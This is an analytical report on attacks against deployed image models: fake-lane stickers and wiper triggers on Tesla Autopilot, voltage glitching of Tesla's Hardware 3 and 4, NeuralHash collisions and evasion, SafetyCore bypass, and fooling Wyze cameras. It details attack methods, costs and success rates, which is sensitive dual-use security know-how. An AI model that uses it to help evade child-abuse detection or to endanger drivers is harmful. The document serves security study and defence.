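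The attacker had the weights and took a single gradient step, which is about the weakest white-box attack. At the smallest perturbation, this fooled the networks on 91% to 100% of 500 pictures that all three had classified correctly. The best filter then restored the right answer for 52% of the attacked pictures on ResNet50 and 26% on MobileNetV2. At larger perturbations, recovery on MobileNetV2 fell below 9%. On EfficientNetB0, no filter restored more than 0.6% at any perturbation size.

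The EfficientNetB0 result needs some caution. Mukta and colleagues note that the network's internal scaling of its input distorted their measurements of picture quality, which stayed constant however strong the attack was. The recovery rate didn't change with the strength of the attack either, and a mismatch in scale could explain both. The MobileNetV2 result is sounder, but three networks are too few to attribute it to the channel-by-channel design. All of these recovery rates are upper bounds because the attacker was weak and unaware of the filter. Even the 52% on ResNet50 would shrink against an attacker who took the filter into account.

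Mukta and colleagues propose using the filters to detect attacks instead. The device would classify each picture with and without the filter, and reject it if the two outputs differed by more than a set amount. Their own measurements suggest that this rule would mostly reject clean pictures. On EfficientNetB0, the filters reduced accuracy on clean pictures by 8 to 45 points, while adversarial outputs reportedly stayed largely unchanged. They have not yet tested the detector, and they concede that an attacker who knew the rule could keep the two outputs close.

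## Tesla Autopilot's move from readable files to encrypted weights

Song and colleagues assume that the attacker already has the factory model. Outsiders have tried to get the real software and models from Tesla's Autopilot, the driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. According to *Glitching AP4*, a talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues on work at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin), the Autopilot computers that Tesla introduced in 2016 and 2017 used Nvidia chips and unencrypted storage. Those introduced in 2019 and 2023, known as Hardware 3 and Hardware 4, use Tesla-designed chips and encrypted storage. On Hardware 4, the weights are also encrypted when they reach the car.

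### Readable files without usable gradients

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), a white paper from Keen Security Lab at the Chinese technology company Tencent, examines the older 2017 computer in a Model S running 2018 software. The researchers gained full control of the computer (root access) through a software flaw that Tesla has since fixed. The firmware image was unencrypted, so they could read the program that runs the vision networks. One large network handled most of the vision tasks, including finding lanes and other cars. A separate small network used the fisheye camera's view through the windscreen to score the likelihood of rain from 0 to 1, and this score controlled the automatic wipers.

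The researchers could read the network's files but still treated it as a black box, because Tesla had converted its 32-bit arithmetic to 8-bit integers for speed and compiled some layers into its own code for the graphics processor. Root access still let them make much better queries than an outsider, who would see only whether the wipers moved. They could replace the camera image just before it reached the network and read the exact score that came out.

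Each query took at least a second, which ruled out the standard black-box methods. A camera picture has about 1.2 million pixels, so estimating one gradient by probing each pixel would take about two weeks. Training a surrogate model on the car's answers was also too slow. The researchers instead used particle swarm optimisation, a search method that needs no gradients. They scored 50 random noise patterns on the car, moved each one towards a mix of its own best version so far and the best version reached by any of the 50, and then scored them all again. One search raised the rain score of a dry picture from 0.0113 to 0.8204, above the score of about 0.25 at which the wipers started, with a change that people could hardly see.

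That attack altered pixels inside the computer, which an attacker cannot do from the roadside. For a physical version, the researchers put a television in the fisheye camera's view and let the car score the camera's images. Scattered black and white dots barely changed the score, perhaps because the camera could not resolve them. Worley noise, a computer-generated texture that resembles water or stone, worked as well as sprinkling water on the windscreen.

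They also attacked the lane detection in two ways. First, they queried the network repeatedly to find patches that would hide a real lane line when placed around it. This worked only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would notice them, and they concluded that the lane detection was robust. They suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines, and that a network that accepts faint lines might also accept false ones. They then painted three tiny squares into a camera picture, and the network detected a lane with high confidence. When they put small stickers on the ground at an intersection, the car followed them into the lane for oncoming traffic.

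| Attack | How the researchers found it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wipers, altered picture | Repeated queries with exact scores | Rain score rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204 |
| Wipers, television | Texture chosen by hand, then repeated queries through the camera | Wipers ran on a dry windscreen |
| Hidden lane line | Repeated queries, then patches on the road | Line disappeared, but the patches were conspicuous |
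| Fake lane | Squares placed by hand, then stickers on the road | Car drove into the oncoming lane |

None of the attacks used gradients. Root access mainly let the researchers test ideas quickly, and the most dangerous attack needed the least testing. Someone with no access to the software could have put stickers in front of an ordinary Tesla and watched the lane display, although this would have been much slower. Once an attacker has a working design, they don't need to tamper with the victim's car. Testing on the real model is much more effective than relying on attacks to transfer from another model, which mostly failed when Wang and colleagues tested commercial sign readers.

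The white paper also covers an intruder who controls the car's computer. After breaking in over a mobile or Wi-Fi connection, the researchers steered the car with a gamepad. This worked without limits when the car was parked or in cruise control at high speed, and up to about 8 km/h after the driver had shifted from reverse to drive. The result supports Song and colleagues' argument that an intruder who can write to the car's computer does not need stickers. Tesla replied that it had fixed the main flaw in 2017 and issued another security update in 2018, both before it received the report.

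### A one-centimetre sticker and Tesla's reply

Tesla also dismissed the lane attack as unrealistic. In the response that Tencent Keen Security Lab published, it said that drivers should always be ready to take over from Autopilot and can do so by steering or braking. It similarly argued that drivers don't encounter televisions in front of their windscreens and can switch the wipers to manual. The wiper attack is mostly a nuisance, but in the lane attack, safety depends on how quickly the driver reacts.

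Some of the same researchers examined this with university colleagues. Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, assume an attacker who owns a car with the same lane detection as the victim's and knows nothing about how it works. They replaced the hand-placed squares with a search over stickers, described by their length, width, brightness and position. For each candidate sticker x, they computed

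S(x) = V_lane(x) / V_sticker(x),

where V_lane adds up the confidence of all the pixels that the network marked as lane, and V_sticker adds up the extra brightness of the sticker's pixels. A high score means a strong fake lane from a faint sticker. They compared five search methods, and particle swarm optimisation found the best stickers.

The researchers call this a black-box attack, but it relied heavily on reading Tesla's files. One file listed the size of the network's lane output, which helped them find that output in the graphics processor's memory. They then modified the vision program to feed in altered pictures and read the results. Unreadable firmware would have hindered them, even though they never used the weights.

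A white sticker on the road, 1.5 metres long and 1 centimetre wide, was enough to produce a fake lane. The car, travelling at about 40 km/h, moved 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane. Jing and colleagues calculate that this took 0.918 seconds, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds that drivers need to react to something unexpected. The 0.918-second figure is probably too low. Starting from a straight course, a car would need a sideways acceleration of about 12 m/s² to move that far in that time, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. At a quarter of that acceleration, the move would take about 1.8 seconds, which would leave an alert driver roughly half a second after reacting and an inattentive driver no time at all.

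Tesla confirmed to Jing and colleagues that the stickers could change the car's behaviour. It repeated that drivers must pay full attention and did not mention a plan to fix the problem. Jing and colleagues propose that the car reject lines that are much narrower than real ones, check the lane against other traffic, satellite positioning and radar, and warn the driver when a lane looks abnormal. These defences would all work even if the attacker had the weights.

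### How Hardware 4 handles the weights

By Hardware 4, Tesla had made the weights much harder to read. Kühnapfel and colleagues describe a scheme that uses three parts of the chip. The main processor runs the driving software, the accelerator runs the neural networks, and small security processors handle keys.

1. The car downloads the encrypted weights from Tesla's servers. A single key, the weight encryption key, unlocks them.
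2. Tesla sends that key in a sealed package. Opening it requires a private key that the car's chip derives from a secret in its own hardware, so copying the package to another car is useless.
3. A security processor checks Tesla's signature, opens the package and encrypts the weight key again, this time with a key that belongs to that one chip. The car keeps the result in flash storage.
4. To run the model, the main processor puts the encrypted weights in a protected memory area for the accelerator. The security processor recovers the weight key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside that area, which they never leave.

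This protects the weights in working memory, where file encryption leaves them exposed on an ordinary chip. On Hardware 4, an intruder who takes over the main processor through a software flaw, as Keen Lab did, would find only encrypted weights. A leaked update file would also be useless without the key.

One weak point in the scheme is that the weight key sits briefly unencrypted in the security processor's memory. Someone who can run their own code on the security processors could therefore take it without learning the keys that protect it. The chip also has key slots, which hold keys that the encryption hardware can use but software cannot read. Tesla keeps the chip's deepest keys there, and Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend using the slots wherever possible.

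### Voltage drops and six seconds of waiting

A chip should prevent this by running only code that its manufacturer has signed. When the Autopilot chip starts, a small, permanently built-in program checks Tesla's root certificate against a stored fingerprint. That certificate is used to verify the signature on the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on. If the first check does not work, an attacker can get their own software past all the later ones.

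Fault injection is a physical attack on this first check. In voltage glitching, one variant, the attacker cuts the chip's supply voltage for a tiny fraction of a second while the chip makes the comparison. The processor may then miscalculate or skip an instruction and accept a certificate it should reject. Most attempts do nothing or crash the chip, so the attacker restarts it and tries again.

Voltage glitching was an old technique when Tesla designed these computers. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) point out that researchers had known about it since the early 2000s. They used it to defeat the entire boot security of an Nvidia chip found in both Tesla's earlier Autopilot hardware and a Mercedes-Benz infotainment system. They say manufacturers must include tampering in their threat models if attackers can handle the device, and they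 warn that a hardware implant could use the method to bypass the protection while a device is in normal use.

Researchers at TU Berlin broke Hardware 3 in the same way and presented the result in December 2023. The chip had no protection against voltage glitching, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024). After several months of tuning their equipment, the researchers extracted program code and user data, although encryption kept some of the data out of reach. Keysight considers the method basic and believes that any professional hardware security laboratory could repeat it with commercial equipment. Keysight sells such equipment, but the low cost of the original attack supports its view. Notebookcheck's *Tesla’s Autopilot hacked by German students* reports that the tools cost 600 euros, and The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla’s autopilot mode* adds that the circuit board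 came from a local scrap dealer.

Almost the same attack worked on Hardware 4, and Kühnapfel and colleagues found "no new mitigations". Tesla introduced that computer in 2023, too early to respond to the December talk but two years after the paper on the Nvidia chip. On one chip, they counted 292 successes in 60,083 attempts, at 33.38 attempts per second. That is one success in about 206 attempts, or one every 6.2 seconds on average. If the attempts are independent, 95% of waits are shorter than about 19 seconds. Another chip may behave differently, and the figures exclude preparation, which takes far longer.

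Kühnapfel and colleagues list what an attacker can extract from there, including the weight encryption key, the key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers and, with a question mark, the key that protects the flash storage. The chip's root key and the keys directly below it seemed to be safe. The researchers do not report decrypting the weights, but they consider them the part of Tesla's intellectual property most at risk.

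*Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* (Katze, 2025) describes a more lasting problem for owners of the older cars. While trying to rescue a discontinued headset, Katze found a flaw in the permanent start-up code of the same Nvidia chip. The flaw gives an attacker the highest level of control through the USB port, and the finished attack needs no voltage glitching. It also works on Tesla's 2016 and 2017 Autopilot computers. No software update can fix the flaw, because the faulty code is part of the chip.

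### One opened computer and the rest of the fleet

Encryption on Hardware 4 mainly changes who can steal the weights. With the 2018 software, anyone who obtained the firmware image could read it, and an attacker could gain root access over a network. A thief now needs an Autopilot computer, though not necessarily from their own car, as well as electronics skills and probably months of work. Many curious owners and most remote attackers will fail, but a competitor or criminal group with money could hire people with those skills. Encryption on the car also does not stop employees who can reach the unencrypted model at headquarters, and outsiders have already tried to bribe a Tesla worker.

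The effort is worthwhile because the model is static and the thief has to succeed only once. Each chip has its own private key, but cars with the same hardware and software have the same weights, so opening one computer exposes the weights for all of them. Giving each car its own weights, as DeepMTD does, would be hard with networks the size of Tesla's.

An update may make a stolen copy worthless, but the same computer can receive the next version and its new key. Tesla could refuse to send updates to a computer it knows is compromised, but the thief might then use the identity key from another scrapped unit. To shut thieves out permanently, Tesla would need a chip that detects voltage drops or repeats its checks, and the chip would protect only the cars built with it.

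Decrypting the weights would not be enough to compute a white-box adversarial sticker. Keen Lab had readable files but could not use gradients because of the 8-bit arithmetic and the private layers. Hardware 4 runs its networks on a Tesla accelerator with its own formats, so the thief would first have to rebuild the network on an ordinary computer. Rebuilding it is laborious but needs doing only once per model design.

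Encrypted weights alone would not have prevented the lane attacks either. The attackers had to feed in images and read out lane positions, and someone who controls the main processor of their own car may still be able to do both. Encryption protects Tesla's investment in the weights better than it protects the public from sticker attacks. Blocking changes to the driving software matters more against those attacks, but the voltage attack defeats that protection too.

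### Tesla's recent measures against its own customers

Tesla's most visible countermeasures since then concern owners who want a feature that the company has locked. Full Self-Driving, the extended version of Autopilot, is not approved in many countries. Tesla builds the same computer into every car and blocks the feature in software, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*. Small modules plugged into the car's internal network can fake the approval. Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, reports in *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move* (2026) that the modules usually cost about 500 euros and that more than 100,000 owners in China had installed one.

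In April 2026 Tesla began detecting these modules remotely and disabling Full Self-Driving in the affected cars, sometimes permanently. Tom's Hardware reports that police in Seoul have identified 80 drivers and seized 21 devices. The drivers face up to two years in prison or a fine of about $15,000.

These owners don't touch the weights, and they are by far the largest group known to have attacked Tesla's driver-assistance software. Remote detection can catch them because they drive connected cars and want to keep using them. It cannot find a model thief working on a scrapped computer, who has no reason to connect it to Tesla until they want a new version of the weights. Remote detection therefore addresses a different threat model from the one behind the encrypted weights, and it does not fix the weakness that TU Berlin found.

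### A crash record that only a hacker could find

CCC, the German hacker association that hosted the TU Berlin talk in 2023, noted in its programme that Autopilot's security protects the code and models from competitors but also prevents outsiders from accessing camera recordings and sensor data that could explain an accident.

That kind of access helped recover evidence from a fatal crash in Florida. In April 2019, the month after Keen Lab's white paper, a Tesla on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver said he had looked away to pick up a dropped phone. Tesla told the victims' side for years that it did not have the car's data from the collision. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, describe how the plaintiffs hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had been taking Autopilot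 computers apart for years. He found the data within minutes in a copy of the computer's storage, where it was marked for deletion. He had objected when Tesla suggested switching the computer on, because an automatic update could have destroyed the evidence.

Tesla later told the court that it had held the data on its own servers all along. Its lawyer called the company's handling "clumsy". The judge found insufficient evidence that the failure to produce the data was intentional, but she ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it. In 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable and awarded $243 million against it, and Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict.

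The recovered record showed that the car had detected a parked vehicle about 52 metres away and a pedestrian about 35 metres away, yet had planned a path straight through the truck the couple were standing beside. Nobody outside Tesla could have established this without the record. Because the vision system had detected the hazard, the dispute could turn to why the car did not react or warn the driver. Tesla argued that the video showed an attentive driver would have had time to stop, while the plaintiffs used it to argue that the car should have warned him. The driver's behaviour also bears on Tesla's answer to the sticker attacks, since he could have overridden Autopilot at any time and did not.

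Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could not extract such data if the same accident happened today, because Tesla has tightened access. Kühnapfel and colleagues, who thank him for supplying hardware, also warn that the "window for 3rd party analysis is closing". If it closes, outsiders would depend on Tesla for evidence in lawsuits against the company.

Privacy gives reasons both for and against locked storage. SoS-VO's *Berlin Researchers Hacked Tesla Autopilot to Unlock 'Elon Mode'* reports that the TU Berlin researchers recovered a video with location data that a previous owner had deleted. If the storage were easy to read, anyone who bought a used computer from a scrap dealer could do the same, so strong encryption protects the owner. But without the break-in, the owner would not have learned that the video was still there. If only the company can read the storage, nobody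 else can check whether it keeps its promises about deletion.

Tesla could reduce the conflict by giving a court or an owner the recordings from a crashed car while keeping its model secret. Hardware 4 makes this possible because one key protects the flash storage and a different one protects the weights. If a neutral laboratory held the storage keys, this would work even when Tesla is a party to the case, but there would be one more place from which keys could leak.

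Testing the vision model is harder to reconcile with secrecy. Keen Lab and Jing et al. found the fake-lane weakness without the weights, but they needed to feed the network pictures and read its outputs. Tesla could lend approved researchers a computer that allows only this. At present it pays outsiders for reporting flaws but leaves them to find the hardware. Posch (2026) notes in *Setting Up Tesla Model 3's Computer For Bug Hunting* that participants must own a Tesla, buy one or obtain its software legally some other way.

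## Image detectors shipped to every user: NeuralHash, SafetyCore and Wyze

Tesla encrypts its weights mainly to protect an investment. People have another reason to take a detector that looks for forbidden or unwanted pictures, because anyone who can run it can search for pictures it gets wrong. Apple, Google and Wyze, a maker of inexpensive home cameras, put such detectors on devices that customers own, and outsiders recovered all three models. Apple had planned for this in a published threat model.

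### What Apple left open to inspection

Apple announced several changes meant to protect children on 5 August 2021, according to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021). One would search the photos that people upload to iCloud, Apple's online storage, for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The phone would use a model called NeuralHash to compute a 96-bit fingerprint, or hash, of each photo. It would then compare this hash with those of illegal images that child-protection organisations had already identified.

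An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, which should stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how it works. The software shrinks the picture x to 360 by 360 pixels, and a network with 1.8 million weights turns it into a list of 128 numbers, M(x). The system then multiplies M(x) by 96 fixed lists of the same length, b_1 to b_96:

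y_i = b_i · M(x), and bit i is 1 if y_i is positive and 0 otherwise.

Each bit of a NeuralHash records which side of a plane the picture falls on. Apple trained the network to place altered copies of a picture close together, so they usually fall on the same side of all 96 planes.

Apple's (2021) *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* deals mostly with threats from Apple itself and from governments. Apple wanted users to be able to rely on the system without trusting Apple or any group of organisations under a single government. It therefore put NeuralHash, the matching code and the number of matches needed to flag an account in the signed operating system, where security researchers could inspect them. Every user would get the same copy, so nobody could secretly give one person a different detector. Moving target defence, which would vary the model from phone to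 phone, would have removed that guarantee.

The list of hashes of illegal images would also ship with every phone, but encrypted. Apple would include only hashes submitted by at least two child-protection organisations under different governments, and would publish a checksum that users could compare with the one on their phones. The remaining technical secrets were the contents of the list and a second hash function that would run only on Apple's servers.

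The review lists seven security and privacy requirements. They cover errors, tampering, targeting and access to innocent pictures, but none requires the system to catch someone trying to avoid detection.

### Thirty matches, a second hash and a reviewer

With each uploaded photo, the phone would send an encrypted record containing the result of the comparison and a reduced copy of the picture. Neither the phone nor Apple could read the result at that stage. Once an account passed a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 matches, Apple's servers could open only the records of the matching pictures.

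The threshold protects against chance errors. In Apple's tests, NeuralHash wrongly matched 3 of 100 million harmless photographs. Apple assumed a worse rate of one in a million to be safe, and called this a margin of two orders of magnitude, though it is only about 33 times the measured rate. If a library has n pictures and each one matches wrongly with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of false matches is λ = np. The chance of reaching 30 is roughly

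λ^30 × e^(−λ) / 30!

For a library of a million pictures, λ is 1 and the chance of being wrongly flagged is about 10^−33. The chance reaches one in a trillion, the most Apple would accept, at roughly six million pictures. If a single match had been enough, it would have been about 1% for someone with 10,000 pictures.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but people often take several almost identical photographs in a row. Sarah Jamie Lewis, quoted in the blog post *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), pointed out that one false match in such a burst could count several times. The formula also does not account for people who create false matches on purpose.

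Apple added two checks for that case. Its servers would first compare the reduced copies with the known images using the second hash, which Apple chose to catch harmless pictures that someone had altered to fool NeuralHash. Human reviewers would then look at any that still matched, and Apple would disable the account and file a report only if they confirmed the finding. The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that the second hash was part of the original design, because Apple's first specification did not mention it. But Apple did describe it before anyone had publicly broken NeuralHash, about a week before according to Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*.

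### Extraction in less than two weeks

Apple had already put a version of NeuralHash into its operating systems. Less than two weeks after the announcement, a developer calling himself Asuhariet Ygvar published a reconstruction made from iOS 14.3, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). OSnews reports that within hours Cory Cornelius had produced a collision, two different pictures with the same hash.

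Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the final one, and that the second hash would catch such pictures. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. His reasoning is sound, because a perceptual hash has to give similar pictures the same hash, which lets an attacker gradually move a picture towards a chosen hash.

Collisions also occur without an attacker. *neuralhash collisions* (2021), from the computer-vision company Roboflow, reports two pairs of different pictures with identical hashes in ImageNet, a large public collection. If the search covered the 1.28 million pictures in the standard training set, it compared about 800 billion pairs. If the hashes were 96 random bits, the chance of even one collision would be about one in 10^17. NeuralHash separates pictures much less well than its length suggests, but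 two collisions in 800 billion comparisons do not contradict Apple's measured error rate.

Struppek and colleagues ran the main academic test of NeuralHash on a copy of the model they took from a Mac. They rebuilt it in standard research software so that they could compute gradients. Across 100,000 pictures, the outputs of their version and a separately extracted copy differed by a single bit.

To test collisions, they hashed 20,580 photographs of dogs as a stand-in for the secret list. They then tried to alter 10,000 other pictures so that each had the same hash as a dog photograph, and succeeded with 90.81% of them. Most of the changes were hard to see, but some left visible patches of colour. For each picture, the researchers chose the dog photograph whose hash was already closest. A real forger would know only a few hashes on the list and would usually have to change more of a picture's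 hash, so their success rate would probably be lower.

Avoiding a match was even easier. The researchers changed the hash of every picture in about five steps on average, with alterations people could barely see. When they changed only a few pixels, they still succeeded with 98.21% of pictures. Educated Guesswork understood Apple's system to need an exact match, so changing a single bit of the hash would have been enough. Allowing for a few different bits would not have helped, because the attack still worked every time when the researchers had to flip half the bits in the hash.

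An attacker could avoid a match without having the model. Apple had said NeuralHash could recognise a picture after resizing and cropping, but Struppek and colleagues found that the hash changed more as they resized or cropped more heavily. Some other ordinary edits changed more than a third of the bits, while moderate compression changed only about 2%. Two months before Apple's announcement, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested perceptual hashes as a black box and avoided detection with more than 99.9% of images while preserving the content.

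Struppek and colleagues also showed that a hash reveals something about the picture. Given only the hash, a simple network guessed which of 1,000 kinds of object the picture showed and was right 4.34% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. This matters most for a service that collects readable hashes from its users. Apple meant its encryption to prevent its servers from reading the hashes of innocent pictures.

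### Framing someone and hiding from the system

An attacker might try to frame someone by sending them harmless-looking pictures whose hashes match the list. The list is encrypted, but Educated Guesswork points out that anyone who has an image on it can compute that image's hash with the extracted model. The attacker would have to get more than 30 such pictures into the victim's iCloud library. The pictures would then have to match under the second hash, which the attacker cannot see, and convince a human reviewer.

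The second hash helps only if it makes different mistakes from NeuralHash. A hash calculated from NeuralHash's output would add nothing, because two pictures that collide under NeuralHash would collide again. Roboflow ran a colliding pair through CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, and CLIP easily distinguished the two pictures. This is encouraging but weak evidence that a second model would help, since nobody had tried to fool CLIP. A forger who suspected that Apple used CLIP or something similar could try to fool both models at once, though that would be harder.

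The second hash meets the conditions that Carlini and colleagues set for a defender's secret. Apple could have replaced it without updating any phones. Attackers could not easily have queried it, because the servers would have sent no answer when a picture failed the check.

Human review is a strong safeguard against harmless-looking forgeries, but it would be less reliable against forgeries made from legal pornography, because a reviewer would see only a reduced copy and might have to judge a person's age. The second hash would also have kept large numbers of false matches from reaching the reviewers. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher quoted by MacRumors, thought forgers could do little more than flood the reviewers with such matches.

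None of these checks stops someone from hiding illegal pictures. The second hash and the reviewers check only pictures that NeuralHash has already matched, so a picture altered to avoid a match never reaches them. Educated Guesswork suggests that the main countermeasure would have been keeping NeuralHash secret. Secrecy would have prevented outsiders from checking it, and the black-box results indicate that it would not have helped much. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on users' devices, says that a change that defeats one perceptual hash is likely to defeat others. A user could also avoid the scan without any skill by turning off iCloud Photos.

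Apple's design could therefore catch only people who took no precautions, though there are probably many of them. According to a lawsuit by the state of West Virginia, Google filed 1.47 million reports of child sexual abuse material in 2023, while Apple filed 267 (Maruf, 2026, *Apple allowed child sexual abuse materials on iCloud for years*). The gap probably reflects mainly how hard each company looks.

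### Why Apple dropped the plan

Apple postponed its CSAM photo-scanning system on 3 September 2021 (TidBITS, *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning*, 2023) and cancelled it in December 2022. The Markup reports that more than 7,500 people signed an open letter against the system, while the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children called it "a game changer".

Apple (2023) wrote in a letter to a child-safety group that it could not build the system without endangering users' security and privacy. It said that scanning private files would give data thieves new ways to get at them, and that searching for one kind of content could lead governments to demand searches for others, such as political or religious material. The letter also mentions that other companies' systems had caught innocent parents who shared pictures of their babies. Apple did not give the collisions as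 a reason.

Apple's review had already proposed an answer to part of this, since independent auditors and the published checksum would have revealed any change to the list. The letter does not explain why Apple no longer found these safeguards sufficient. One possible reason is that they reveal a change without preventing it. If a government passed a law ordering Apple to search for something else, the auditors could report the change but not stop it, and a better hash would not have solved this problem.

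When Apple cancelled the plan, it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos, which prevents Apple from reading them. Struppek and colleagues had argued that a second hash on the server would require Apple to be able to decrypt everyone's photos. Apple's design avoided that requirement by putting low-resolution copies in the encrypted records and opening only those that matched.

American courts have not forced Apple to revive the plan. In July 2026 a federal judge, Noel Wise, dismissed a lawsuit on behalf of 2,680 victims because the law protects online services from liability for what their users store (The Straits Times, *Apple wins dismissal of lawsuit over child sexual abuse material on iCloud*). She wrote that companies may search for child sexual abuse material but don't have to, and she urged lawmakers to act. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Apple Defeats Liability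 for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* (2026) criticises her for giving little attention to encryption.

West Virginia's lawsuit against Apple continues in state court (Douglas 2026, *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court*). The state calls NeuralHash far inferior to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash. PhotoDNA usually runs on a company's servers, so the algorithm can stay secret, according to Educated Guesswork. This requires the company to be able to read every picture it checks.

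### SafetyCore and the sender of an unwanted picture

Apple did keep Communication Safety, a detector that runs entirely on the phone, blurs nude pictures and warns children about them. In the 2021 review, Apple argued that adversarial pictures could do little harm here, because Apple receives nothing and a child who opens a wrongly blurred picture sees something harmless. Parents of younger children could receive an alert, but they could check the picture on the child's phone. Apple could also say at the time that adults were not exposed because the feature was unavailable to them, but by 2023 it had added a similar warning for all users.

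Google's equivalent is SafetyCore, an Android service introduced in November 2024 that other apps can use to classify sensitive pictures. In Google Messages, it blurs pictures that seem to contain nudity and shows a warning. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) of the security firm Skyld AI extracted the model from a Google Pixel 6. It was in an unencrypted file, as models are in many other Android apps. The model takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and returns four scores, at least one of which is above 0.5 when the picture is explicit.

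Google had converted the weights to 8-bit integers, one of the obstacles that kept Keen Lab from computing gradients on Tesla's network. For SafetyCore it was no obstacle. The file has to include the numbers that relate each integer w_q to the original weight w, a scale s and an offset z, because the phone needs them to run the model. Anyone can therefore recover an approximate weight:

w ≈ s × (w_q − z)

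If s is 0.01 and z is 3, a stored value of 53 stands for a weight of about 0.5. A publicly available tool converted the whole network this way, and Guyomard and colleagues saw no significant difference between the result and the original. SafetyCore also uses a standard format whose operations are public, so it has no private layers like Tesla's.

Guyomard and colleagues used gradients from the rebuilt model to slightly alter three harmless pictures, then sent them to an Android phone. Google Messages blurred all three. They write that the same method lets an explicit picture through unblurred, but for ethical reasons they did not demonstrate this. They also give no success rate for either kind of attack, so their claim that attackers can fully bypass the filter with any picture goes beyond their evidence.

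The claim is still plausible, because the calculation is the same in both directions and a classifier with no special training rarely resists a white-box attack. It is less certain how well altered pictures survive normal use. Guyomard and colleagues made their pictures exactly the size the model expects and avoided JPEG compression, which would have removed part of the change. A messaging service that resizes or compresses pictures might spoil some attacks by accident.

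The adversary here wants to send a nude picture to someone who does not want to see it. The sender needs no access to the recipient's phone because, according to Guyomard and colleagues, all Android devices share the same model. The sender may not need the weights either, because they could send altered pictures to their own second phone and see which ones it blurs. That would be slower, and nobody has reported how well it works against SafetyCore.

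Guyomard and colleagues offer few remedies. They mention adversarial training, which usually reduces accuracy, and warn that encrypting the file would not stop an attacker from copying the model when the app loads it. Old adversarial pictures may fail against a new version of the model, so regular updates are a weak form of moving target defence. The attacker would then have to extract the model again, which takes little effort if the file is unencrypted.

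Guyomard and colleagues also tried to reconstruct typical training pictures from the weights. Success would be serious for a model trained on explicit images, but they failed, they think because the training pictures were too varied and the categories overlapped too much.

### Wyze cameras and the burglar with a poster

Wyze's detector is used to determine whether a home camera should alert its owner to a person outside. Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) examined it in *AI'll Be Watching You* for HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems and has an interest in showing that such systems are vulnerable. They found the detection model inside one of the camera's software libraries instead of in a separate file. Wyze's servers would send that library to anyone who supplied the camera model and firmware version, both of which are public.

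To run the detector on their own pictures, the researchers first took control of a camera through a software flaw. Wyze had already fixed the flaw in one model, but it reappeared in the next, released in March 2024. Wyze patched it again after HiddenLayer reported it, so this part of the work does not depend on HiddenLayer's word alone.

The researchers ran the detector on the camera and read its scores instead of computing gradients, because the model was in a chip maker's proprietary format and they could not simulate the chip's accelerator on an ordinary computer. The camera alerts its owner only if the score for a person is above 0.5. Keen Lab had used much the same method on Tesla's wipers.

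Once they controlled the camera, the researchers could also edit its settings to suppress detections, or make it report a person as a package. Neither attack required knowledge of the weights.

A burglar can normally change only what the camera sees. The researchers pasted pictures of other objects over people in photographs and printed the ones that lowered the score most. They then tested the prints by holding them up in front of a person.

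| Picture held up | Score for a person | Score for the other object | Score for a person with the print masked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | No detection | 0.87 (vehicle) | 0.82 |
| Dog | 0.45 | 0.74 (pet) | 0.81 |

Both prints would have prevented an alert. The camera still recognised a person when the researchers blanked out the print (last column), so the car or dog caused the drop.

The effect depended heavily on distance and angle, and Tracey and colleagues concluded that the prints were too unreliable for a real attack. That conclusion is more credible because a security vendor has little reason to play down an attack, but it applies only to the prints. An attacker with gradients could optimise a pattern for many distances and angles at once, as researchers do for road signs. The HiddenLayer team promised a second article on adversarial examples in the physical world.

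### When a second check on a server helps

Whether having the model mattered depended on what the attacker wanted to achieve:

| Attack | Who would attempt it | Did it need the weights? | What remains once the model is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing someone with NeuralHash | A personal enemy or a government | Yes, and at least one hash from the list | Threshold, secret second hash, human review |
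| Hiding pictures from NeuralHash | The owner of the phone | No | Nothing |
| Fooling SafetyCore | The sender of a picture | The researchers used them, but repeated tries might be enough | The recipient's own judgement |
| Fooling a Wyze camera | A burglar | No, only the camera's scores | The difficulty of controlling distance and angle |

Only Apple's protection against framing was designed to work with a public model. It does in theory, but Apple never switched the system on or published the second hash, so nobody has attacked the complete design.

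A second check could reduce either false alarms or missed detections in the other detectors, but not both. Suppose two independent detectors each miss 10% of what they should catch and wrongly flag 1% of harmless pictures. If both have to agree to flag a picture, false alarms fall to 0.01%, but misses rise to 19%. If either one is enough, misses fall to 1%, but false alarms rise to about 2%. Apple required both checks to agree, which makes sense when a mistake could lead to a police investigation.

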